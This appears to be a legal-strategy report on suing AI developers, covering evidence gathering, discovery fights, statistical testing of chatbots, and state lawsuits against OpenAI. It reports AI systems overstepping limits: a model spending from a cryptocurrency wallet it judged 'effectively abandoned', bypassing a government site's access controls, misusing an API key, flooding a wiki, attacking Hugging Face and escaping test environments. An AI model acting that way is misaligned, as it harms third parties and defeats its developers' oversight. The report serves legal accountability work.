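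These rules are hard on plaintiffs when the defendant has all the records. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a "Catch-22" in which plaintiffs need facts found only in the records to justify access to them. Some law professors propose requiring defendants to disclose key facts before asking for dismissal, but no such rule exists, so plaintiffs have to find their first facts elsewhere.

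### What plaintiffs can collect before filing

The user's chat logs are the best evidence in most injury cases. They show what the model wrote, when, and in reply to what, and the company can check them against its own copy. Anyone with access to the account can usually download them. The logs don't show whether other users received similar replies or whether anyone at the company noticed. People whom a user attacked have no logs unless the police or the user's family provide them.

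The Tumbler Ridge families have had to rely on other sources. According to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman apologised publicly in the week before the families sued. The acknowledgement gives them one fact the company can't easily deny. They still need documents or witnesses to prove the alleged dispute between OpenAI's staff and managers over the shooter's account.

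#### Company reports of misbehaving models

Under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026, OpenAI reports cases in which its models took unauthorised actions. The company began with six reports and had listed 19 incidents a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one in which a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it. In its written reasoning, the model first questioned whether it had permission, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another incident, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

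A plaintiff can use such a report at trial, because a company's own statements are admissible against it. The report also shows when the company learned of a problem. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered on May 25, 2026 that a model had used someone else's API key, a password for software, without authorisation. The company therefore knew, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, that its models might misuse credentials. Late discovery can help either side. OpenAI didn't learn of the June wallet incident until September, so it can deny that it knew at the time, but the wallet's owner can argue that OpenAI should have been watching.

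The reports also describe what OpenAI has done since, such as blocking models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use later repairs to prove negligence or a defect, but plaintiffs may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it. California courts, however, admit later repairs in strict product liability cases.

Any OpenAI employee can ask the company to disclose an incident, but technical staff decide whether to do so, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. The company warned that its first six reports were not a full account and did not show how often its models misbehave. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that the company has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. The reports may also leave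 out the facts a plaintiff needs most. For example, OpenAI did not name the government website involved in one incident, so a lawyer looking for a client would have to work out whose data the model took.

Other companies' documents are useful too. Anthropic describes incidents in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 21 incidents from recent Anthropic system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more will have more entries, so these counts don't show that Anthropic's models behave worse. METR warns that many public accounts contain very little information and that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

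#### Outside investigators

Independent researchers can sometimes find evidence that a company has not disclosed. In September 2026, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed the episode, explaining that it did not consider it a security incident.

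Plaintiffs can copy this method in other cases. An agent that acts on someone else's system leaves traces there that the developer can't delete. A possible victim should save its server logs immediately, since many organisations overwrite them within weeks.

#### Warnings from executives

Executives' public warnings have limited value as evidence. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), Altman has called for slower development and warned that AI could soon improve itself and slip beyond human control. This shows that he knew of a general danger, which may help to prove that a loss of control was foreseeable, but not that a particular model had a particular fault.

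A company's assessment of its present safeguards is more useful. OpenAI wrote in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. A plaintiff could compare that sentence with how the company monitored its agents at the time. Altman's remark the same week that the world should trust companies to do the right thing is too vague to be false, so it would help little in a deception case.

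#### Whistleblowers

Employees can supply facts that public documents don't contain, such as who objected to a release and what managers replied. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, saying that people in the industry had good reason to believe AI could end humanity by the end of the decade. Several other former employees then spoke publicly about their own resignations. A court needs first-hand facts rather than opinions like Coxon's, so a former engineer who remembers which test the company skipped, and when, is a better witness than a famous researcher with a high estimate of extinction risk.

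Lawyers have to be careful with what employees bring them. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover staff who work on serious safety risks and report to the state, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but they don't cover giving documents to a private plaintiff's lawyer. A separate federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee considering either route needs their own lawyer, since the plaintiff's lawyer represents someone else. A lawyer who uses privileged or stolen documents risks losing the evidence, and possibly the case.

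#### Public records

Public-records laws apply to government bodies, so people can't use them to get a developer's files directly. But they can request what the developer sent to an agency, and what a public body recorded when an AI agent interfered with its systems. The University of New Mexico and the Philadelphia police are subject to their states' records laws. Agencies can withhold trade secrets, security details and material from open investigations, and they often take months to answer. Under SB 53, the incident reports that developers file with California are also exempt from public-records requests. The state attorney general can use those reports, which gives a state suit an advantage over a private one.

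### Obtaining the company's records

In a case about a chatbot, the plaintiff will ask for the safety tests, messages and minutes about the decision to release the model, and records of which behaviour the company rewarded in training. They will also want the company's logs of the user's account, including any internal warnings. In a case about an agent, the equivalent records are the agent's transcripts, the design of the test environment and any alerts that staff received.

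Federal courts order parties to produce material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Cen and colleagues studied how companies and agencies resist such requests. They started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, followed the citations, and then used AI research tools to search court files for hard-to-find orders. They included older disputes over automated systems because few AI cases have reached a final judgment. Their sample was not random, so the study shows which objections come up but not how often courts accept them.

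Courts refused to order disclosure of the source code for TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which someone sought it. Nearly all of the requests came from criminal defendants, who generally have narrower rights to discovery than civil plaintiffs, so the figure probably overstates the difficulty of getting evidence in a civil suit against a developer.

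Companies often resist disclosing trade secrets by arguing that a competitor could exploit them, or that a general description of the system is enough. In 2015 a California appeal court accepted the second argument for TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. A New Jersey court rejected it in 2021, partly because an audit of a similar program had found an undocumented choice to exclude some data, which could overstate the evidence of guilt. Courts usually protect trade secrets by letting only the other side's lawyers and experts see the material.

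A judge may refuse a request for evidence that would be too burdensome to produce. In a copyright suit by authors against Meta, the judge refused access to the raw data behind a model's fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts its behaviour, because there was too much of it. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company gave the newspaper's lawyers computers for searching its training data. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, some of their results were deleted, and each side blamed the other. Judges can limit the burden by ordering a sample first or making the plaintiff pay part of the cost, but even a sample is expensive to analyse.

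Sometimes a record is missing because nobody made it. Idaho, for example, had never tested the accuracy of a tool that set disabled people's care budgets. In a negligence case, the absence of such a record may itself be evidence of carelessness. Witnesses can also be wrong about what exists. Meta's witnesses denied that there were logs of its downloads from a pirate library, but the company later produced them. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned of another Meta database only because a document they had received linked to it. A good discovery plan therefore includes questioning engineers about where the company keeps its records.

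*Privilege.* Workday, which sells hiring software, withheld internal audits, arguing that they were confidential legal work. AI developers that run safety tests through their lawyers could make the same argument. Giving facts to a lawyer doesn't make them privileged, but a dispute over privilege can take months.

Developers also replace models, and a test of the current version may prove nothing about the old one. Before or at filing, the plaintiff should send a letter demanding that the company keep the exact model, its standing instructions, its safety filters and the relevant logs. If the company then loses electronic records, a federal judge can order measures to repair the damage, but can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the company only if it meant to deprive the plaintiff of them.

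Cen and colleagues point out that one kind of access can often replace another. A plaintiff who can't have the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, may be able to prove the same point with internal test results and permission to run queries. To help judges choose, they propose a test that first asks whether the plaintiff lacks the proof and could make the case with the company's level of access. The judge would then divide the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company. Benefit is what the plaintiff would have to spend to get equivalent access, and risk is the possible loss multiplied by its probability. The judge would compare this ratio with the ratio for the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. Finally, the company could offer a substitute that works equally well.

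In an invented example, a family needs at least to query the version of a chatbot their son used. Equivalent access would cost them $2 million, and the expected loss to the company is $1 million, so the ratio is 2. A request for internal test results worth $3 million to the family, with the same expected loss, has a ratio of 3 and passes. The model's weights might be worth $20 million to the family, but a 2% chance of a leak costing $5 billion is an expected loss of $100 million, so the ratio is 0.2 and the request fails.

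Judges would struggle to find real figures for the test, and the company would supply most of the estimates of risk. The test is more useful to litigators as a reminder to start by requesting the evidence that would prove the claim at the least risk. Cen and colleagues found that when courts did order disclosure, the flaws it revealed often led to settlement.

### The order for 20 million conversations

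The biggest discovery ruling against a frontier developer so far came in a copyright case. News organisations suing OpenAI in New York asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the proposal.

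OpenAI (2025) appealed to the district judge, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the claims and that the order invaded the privacy of millions of uninvolved people. On January 5, 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that conversations without the plaintiffs' articles still mattered because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the news. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a confidentiality order protected them enough. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government taps.

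The ruling helps other plaintiffs answer the privacy objection, but it binds no other court. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein found only that Wang's orders were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". That is a lenient standard of review. The argument about competition has no equivalent in a case about a suicide. A bereaved family would have to argue that other people's conversations show how often the model encourages self-harm and what the company could have noticed. Those conversations would be much more sensitive than requests for news, and removing names does not hide the identity of someone who has described their life in detail. A request limited to conversations that OpenAI's own systems flagged would be easier to defend.

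The same case shows how long such fights take. In January 2025 the plaintiffs first complained that OpenAI was deleting logs, as Wang (2025) recorded in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* when she ordered the company to keep them that May. The duty to save new logs ended in September 2025, so plaintiffs elsewhere can't rely on it. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news organisations asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its search tools, according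 to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*.

### Proving what a model would have done

A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, according to learned probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. If the log survives, the plaintiff can prove what the model did. But the company may call the reply a freak event, or argue that a safer design would have made no difference. The plaintiff then has to show how often the model behaves this way and how often the safer version would.

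Testing can answer both questions if the expert runs enough tests. Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal user in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. An expert who replays such a conversation 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same arithmetic weakens a company's claim to have tested its product. A hundred tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and even a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a thousand failures in a million conversations.

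The expert can test a safer design by replaying the conversation up to the critical message, with and without the missing safeguard. If the model gives a harmful reply 60 times in 1,000 without it and three times in 1,000 with it, the safeguard would probably have prevented the reply. This doesn't prove that the user would have lived, because the replay keeps his messages fixed, and he might have written different ones to a safer chatbot weeks earlier. The family would still need a psychiatrist to testify about his condition, and friends or relatives to describe how he changed.

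A court may exclude an expert's test of a chatbot if the expert used a different version or different settings than the user had. A public version may lack the user's saved history or the instructions the company had given the model at the time. Testing before filing is still worthwhile, since even a rough result can make a complaint plausible. The New York Times attached to its complaint examples of a model reproducing its articles. A plaintiff who runs such tests should record every attempt, including failures, because the company will ask how many prompts it took.

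An agent's written reasoning is useful evidence of how an incident unfolded, but doubts about permission expressed in that reasoning do not show what the developer knew or intended. Proof that an engineer read the transcripts and did nothing would be much stronger evidence of that. Plaintiffs may also be able to use *res ipsa loquitur*, an old negligence rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident if such accidents do not normally happen without it and the defendant controlled the cause. The rule fits fairly well when an agent escapes from a test environment run entirely by its developer, though the developer can reply that nobody knows how often careful companies have escapes. It fits poorly when a model gives a harmful reply in a long conversation, because the user helped shape the conversation.

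### Defending a transparency law: *xAI v. Bonta*

A litigator can also improve the evidence for future cases by defending the laws that require companies to publish it. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to post a high-level summary of the data they used to train their generative AI systems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources of the data, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it.

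xAI sued Attorney General Rob Bonta to block the law. It argued that the law was too vague, compelled speech and would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He thought that it probably regulated only commercial speech, which the First Amendment protects less, because it gives consumers information for choosing between products. As Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains, he found xAI's account of its trade secrets too general, and he did not finally decide that the law was constitutional.

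xAI appealed. In July, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups, filed an amicus brief comparing the summary to an ingredient label. Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026) adds that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business. The appeal court heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

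The summaries will help only some plaintiffs. An illustrator may learn which dataset to check, but not whether it contains a particular drawing. The information might matter more in a case about abusive images. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset only because they could inspect it. Knowing the sources of a chatbot's training data will rarely explain why it encouraged a suicide, and is almost no help in showing how a developer contained an agent.

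The appeal court's reasoning could affect many more cases, because SB 53 also compels disclosure by requiring developers to publish their safety procedures. If the court treats compelled disclosure like an ordinary product label, SB 53 will be easier to defend. If it requires a much stronger justification from the state, developers will probably challenge SB 53 next, and plaintiffs could lose evidence they have just begun to receive. LASST's brief was an inexpensive way to influence the evidence in later suits, but xAI chose the case and the timing.

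### Signs that a case will stall

Most of these problems are visible before filing, and a litigator can solve some of them:

- Nobody saved the conversation, and the user or the company has deleted the account.
- The plaintiff can't say which model was involved, or roughly when.
- Everything specific about the company's conduct comes from unnamed people in news reports, and none of them will testify.
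- The claim depends on a version that the company has retired, and nobody has asked it to keep a copy.
- The important records belong to a business that used the model and is not a defendant. Courts protect outsiders more strongly against demands for documents.
- The company can plausibly say that a human made the decision, and the plaintiff has no record of how that person used the system.
- The harm appears only as a small increase across many users, and the plaintiff can't pay for the testing that would reveal it.
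- Every qualified expert works for the developer, or hopes to.

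## Judging civil-society backing and political consensus

Civil-society backing is support for a case from nonprofits, affected communities, experts and funders. These supporters may be able to provide an independent expert, or the money to test a model thousands of times, if the plaintiff lacks them. Political consensus is agreement across parties and branches of government that the conduct at issue should be restrained. A lawsuit can succeed without either, but they affect how long the plaintiff can keep going and whether a win lasts.

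### What backers contribute

Money matters most between the motion to dismiss and trial, when costs rise fastest. Even states run short of it. In April 2026, Iowa's attorney general asked for permission to hire a private law firm, Kibler Fowler & Cave, to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) predicts numerous depositions, several expert reports and legal claims that no court has yet decided. Iowa proposed a contingent fee, under which the firm is paid only if the state recovers money. Nonprofits that seek only an injunction depend on donors instead.

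Supporters can also provide expertise. In Garcia's case against Character.AI, the Center for Humane Technology acted as a consultant to her lawyers. It taught them how the app worked and studied similar chatbots, which helped them argue that her son's experience was not an isolated case. In federal court, the other side usually can't question a consultant who won't testify.

Other groups publish tests that anyone can use. Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, 2026, and its complaint cites a test by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, which gave ChatGPT for Teens more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. The chatbot offered no help, not even a hotline number, in a quarter of cases, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026). With 200 prompts, chance could move that figure by about six percentage points either way, so the sample size is not the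 main weakness. OpenAI is more likely to argue that the prompts don't resemble what teenagers really write, or that a group campaigning for children's safety chose them to make the product fail.

Supporters also find plaintiffs, because a bereaved parent is more likely to call a group that has helped other parents. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen suits against OpenAI before adding four more on October 14. Publicity about the suits reaches more families. The Center counted more than 150 news stories about Garcia's case by June 2025. Amicus briefs matter mainly on appeal, where judges set rules that apply beyond the case.

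Civil-society groups can also check whether a settlement is working after a case ends. Someone outside the agreement has to do this, because the company and the attorney general who signed it both have reasons to call it a success. In May 2026, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked California's attorney general to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI complete its conversion to a for-profit structure. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says the trial of Musk's lawsuit revealed new evidence that the company abandoned its charitable mission. The coalition could ask for a review but could not require one. Groups that want more power need to press for it while the parties are still negotiating, for example by getting regular public reports written into the terms.

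### What backing costs

Supporters often agree on the defendant but want different things from the case. A parents' group may be satisfied with an offer of strict age checks, while a group worried about human extinction may see age checks as a distraction and want outside audits before each release. Legal ethics rules forbid funders from directing the lawyer's judgment, but a client who disappoints them may lose funding for the next stage.

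Contingent fees create a similar problem in state cases, because a firm paid from the money recovered gains nothing from a change in the product. In 2010 California's Supreme Court allowed local governments to use contingent-fee firms in a public nuisance case, provided the governments' own lawyers kept control of the case.

Working with allies also gives lawyers less control over what is said. The company can quote an ally's exaggerated press release in its brief, and a draft complaint sent to a friendly campaign group may lose its confidentiality. Jurors may discount even an expert's careful work if they learn that the expert's employer raises money by attacking AI companies.

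Claimants can check most of this before filing by asking for specific commitments. A funder should say how much it will pay and up to which stage. Experts should hand over all their past statements on the subject, because the defence will find them. Each group should write down which settlements it would oppose. If two important supporters would each oppose what the other most wants, it is better to give one of them a smaller role, such as filing an amicus brief.

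### What political consensus does for a case

Political consensus influences judges through the law, even though they are not supposed to count votes. To decide whether a practice is "unfair" or a nuisance, a judge often looks at which conduct legislatures have already condemned. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in its complaint against OpenAI, cites the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) to show that protecting young children's data is settled public policy, but brings the claim itself under Florida law. No comparable statute sets a limit on how much risk of extinction a company may create.

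Consensus also makes a win harder to undo, because a legislature that opposes a ruling on nuisance or consumer law can overturn it by changing the statute. But consensus doesn't decide cases by itself. Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, and xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to block the ban, partly because xAI had waited 81 days after the law's enactment to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026).

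The number of attorneys general involved matters more directly in settlement talks. A company pays a large sum to end its legal trouble, and paying one state doesn't end it if forty others can still sue. The more attorneys general are willing to act together, the more a joint settlement is worth to the company, and the harder it is for the company to settle with one state at a low price that the rest are then expected to accept.

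Agreement is easy to overestimate, since signing a letter takes little effort. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general signed a letter urging AI companies to protect children from harmful chatbots. In June 2026, 42 joined a subpoena to OpenAI. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* (The Innovation Attorney) explains that one attorney general usually leads and a single subpoena gathers evidence for everyone. By early December at least twelve states had sued, but only Florida and Arkansas clearly ask a judge to restrict the development of new models. Many more officials will share the concern behind a case than will support the order it seeks, so a litigator should ask which ones would support the order.

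Elections can also change a case's political support. Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 elected an attorney general three weeks later, and a new attorney general can drop a predecessor's case.

### The argument for suing without consensus

Many human-rights lawyers would reverse this criterion and treat a lack of political consensus as a reason to sue. If both political parties want to restrain a company, they can pass a law, and a lawsuit adds little. Courts are most useful to people whom the majority ignores, so a plaintiff who waits for agreement gives up the main advantage of going to court.

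School desegregation shows that a court can declare a right without political consensus but may need political support to enforce it. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools when Southern politicians were united in defending them. Ten years later, only about one in a hundred Black children in the former Confederate states went to school with white children. The share rose quickly once Congress let the federal government sue school districts and withhold their funding.

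A blocked legislature differs from a divided public. When Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach, a Republican, sued OpenAI, he said that Congress had received over 150 AI bills and that most had not had a committee vote. In HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026), he calls it "foolish" to wait. Kobach had enough allies but lacked a legislature that would act. A lawsuit has the best chance of helping in this situation, because officials are ready to enforce what the court orders.

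A plaintiff who is worried about catastrophe and has fewer allies can compensate by relying on old, widely accepted rules. Most people agree that companies shouldn't break into other people's computers or lie about their products, whatever they think of superintelligence. The plaintiff can win on those grounds before politicians agree about the larger danger, as long as the requested court order doesn't need politicians' help to work.

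### Florida's suit

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026. Attorney General James Uthmeier, a Republican, sued Sam Altman personally as well as the company. The complaint has ten counts, including negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, along with claims under the state's consumer-protection law. It alleges that ChatGPT helped plan shootings, encouraged suicides and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Florida wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. The private firm Keller Postman is working on the case with the state's lawyers.

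OpenAI moved the case to federal court on July 2, arguing that the count based on children's privacy raised a federal question. Florida had expected this and disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, whom President Trump had appointed. By September 10 she had sent it back, holding that she lacked jurisdiction, as Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports. The move delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks. Other states can avoid this delay by leaving out the federal statute, though they would lose a clear standard to measure the company against.

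On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state judge for a temporary injunction. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) lists the orders he wants. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new models without safety guardrails and approval from an independent third party;
- stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida, and stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent and reliable age checks;
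- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login;
- stop the chatbot from presenting itself as human, including by using the first person;
- stop it from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

Uthmeier argues that a state enforcing this consumer law needs to show only that it will probably win. A bereaved family would normally also have to prove irreparable harm.

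The motion relies heavily on the industry's own warnings. Five days earlier, Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans will keep control of them. According to the motion, the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his sailors to do. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the motion also cites attacks by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and on RubyGems, a service for sharing software.

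OpenAI replied that it had just paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*. The pause ended on October 1. Courts are generally wary of denying an order because of a voluntary pause, since the company can end it at any time. Altman's speech helps Florida less than Uthmeier suggests, because a person can consistently want a limit on every company and oppose one that applies only to his own.

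The judge had not ruled by mid-November, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as the latest event in the case. The judge can grant the motion in part. The order on young children's data is the easiest to justify, because federal rules already define what consent requires. The ban on the chatbot's use of the first person would restrict what it may say, which invites a First Amendment challenge. The ban on new models is the most ambitious, because a judge in a rural Florida county would control research in San Francisco under a trade practices law. For that ban, the motion would also need to define an acceptable third party.

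### Eight states sue at once

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. The attorneys general called themselves bipartisan, but Arizona's Kris Mayes was the only Democrat. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight share the same lawyers and that large passages of the complaints are identical.

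The shared theory is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were not. The states say the company created a false appearance of safety through its nonprofit status, which it largely abandoned; a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, which it didn't keep; and age ratings of 12+ and 13+ for the app. As evidence of harm, they cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. They also claim that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and humanlike to keep users engaged, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

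A state can prove deception more easily than causation. Hunt pointed to the same broken pledge on safety research, but unlike an attorney general, he had to show that he was injured himself. The state must show that OpenAI made misleading statements, and it can win penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The deaths still matter because they help a jury see why the statements were important.

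The states want penalties, clear disclosure of risks and an end to the practices they call deceptive. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that the details vary because the states' laws do. Arkansas goes furthest, asking the court to halt tests of advanced models and the development of self-improving ones until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* attributes the demand about self-improving models to the states in general, but TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* attributes it to Arkansas alone.

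Iowa added a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which is a sensible way to plead an uncertain claim. Consumer law protects people who buy or use things, and nobody had bought the models that escaped during a test. MLex reported that some observers see a mismatch between these laws and internal tests of noncommercial products. If an Iowa judge agrees, Iowa loses only that count.

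Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that suing separately lets each state use its own consumer law. Nebraska's Mike Hilgers wants Nebraska parents on the jury. Separate suits also spread the risk, because a trial judge's ruling in Idaho doesn't bind a court in Kansas. But a weak paragraph shared by all eight complaints weakens every case, and once one judge finds the flaw, OpenAI's lawyers can cite that ruling to the other seven.

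More states have joined since. Texas sued under its deceptive-practices law. The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) prints an announcement that repeats a long passage of Florida's complaint almost word for word. Oregon's Democratic attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued for at least $2 billion, a figure based on the number of children in the state who use ChatGPT or have access to it. With California, that makes at least twelve states, nine with Republican attorneys general and three with Democratic ones.

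### The Meta cases as a model

The states had already used this approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Thirty-three states sued it together in federal court in 2023, and others filed in their own courts, alleging that it designed its apps to keep children hooked, misled the public about the dangers and collected young children's data without consent. Bernard and Hendrix call Meta's August 2026 settlement over teenagers' use of social media a landmark, and think it may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue other technology companies. They trace the engagement and data claims against OpenAI to the Meta cases.

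New Mexico's separate suit against Meta shows what one state can win on its own. A jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 each brought the total to $375 million. In August 2026 a court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to repair the public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida's maximum is twice as high, so OpenAI could owe up to $750 million for the same number of wilful violations there.

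The comparison has limits. Whistleblowers and discovery brought out years of social media companies' internal research on teenagers, and the states suing OpenAI have much less such evidence so far. Meta also didn't write the posts its users saw, so it had a stronger defence under Section 230 than OpenAI has. The sequence of moves carries over best: investigating jointly, suing under state consumer law, staying in state court, and negotiating once the company faces many trials.

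### Why child safety gathers more support

Child safety has drawn broader bipartisan action from attorneys general than agent safety has. The 44 who wrote about chatbots and children came from both parties. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 about the Hugging Face attack, asking it to preserve records and halt certain high-risk cybersecurity tests, were all Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, also built his entire November suit around the attack, but the two parties have acted on agent safety separately and in smaller numbers.

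Child safety has several advantages as a cause. The victims are identifiable children with parents, and the harm has already happened. Legislatures have protected children in many other settings, so the legal tools exist. The remedies are modest, since a company can check users' ages and keep developing AI. West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, said his suit was not meant to hold back the technology, which he expects to cure cancer and keep America ahead of China. Someone with his views can support an order to protect teenagers but will probably oppose a freeze on new models of the kind four nonprofits requested in November.

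Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. People also disagree about the remedy, because slowing down, the most direct one, could let competitors get ahead. Opinion polls can hide these disagreements, since people who worry about losing control of AI may not think a judge should stop OpenAI from training a model. A litigator who commissions a poll should ask about the specific court order and include the best argument against it in the question.

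Recent suits combine the two subjects. Florida's complaint argues that ChatGPT is defectively designed partly because its makers believe AI could cause "the extinction of humanity", then describes suicide and violence as the more immediate dangers. Iowa and Nebraska cite both a teenager's death and the Hugging Face attack. A claim that OpenAI exaggerated its safety covers both kinds of harm, so a state can present evidence about agents in a case that jurors will see as about children.

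Combining claims about harm to teenagers with demands about model development may help the safety cause more through publicity than through court orders. A judge who has heard about teenagers' deaths can order age checks, warnings and a large penalty without restricting AI agents. In settlement talks, the demands about model development are the easiest to trade away, because few voters will notice if they are dropped. Groups that care most about those demands should ask the attorney general early whether they are essential or only a bargaining position.

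### Have lawsuits changed legislation?

The Center for Humane Technology says suits like Garcia's led seven states to introduce chatbot bills in 2025. It also says that her case prompted Senate offices to write to chatbot companies, and that a second suit against Character.AI, in Texas, led the state's attorney general to open an investigation.

The timing fits, because Garcia sued in late 2024, just before the 2025 legislative sessions began. The link is clearest in California, where Garcia campaigned for SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and lets people injured by a violation sue. The required procedure closely matches what she alleged Character.AI lacked.

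But chatbots were spreading fast at the time, and legislators had other reasons to act. The August 2025 letter from 44 attorneys general highlighted leaked documents in which Meta allowed its chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children", according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird demands companies end predatory AI interactions with kids*, from the Iowa Attorney General's Office. The letter also cited alleged cases of chatbots encouraging suicide and murder. Journalists, not litigators, had uncovered the Meta documents. The leak came too late to have prompted the bills introduced that spring, but it shows that lawsuits were one source of pressure among several.

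A better test would compare the bills with what the lawsuits added to the debate. If the lawsuits influenced the bills, sponsors should name them, bills should repeat their specific complaints, and states where a family had sued should have acted earlier than similar states where none had. California meets the first two conditions. Nobody has done the comparison for the other states, so the Center's claim is plausible for the content of some bills but unproven for the number of bills.

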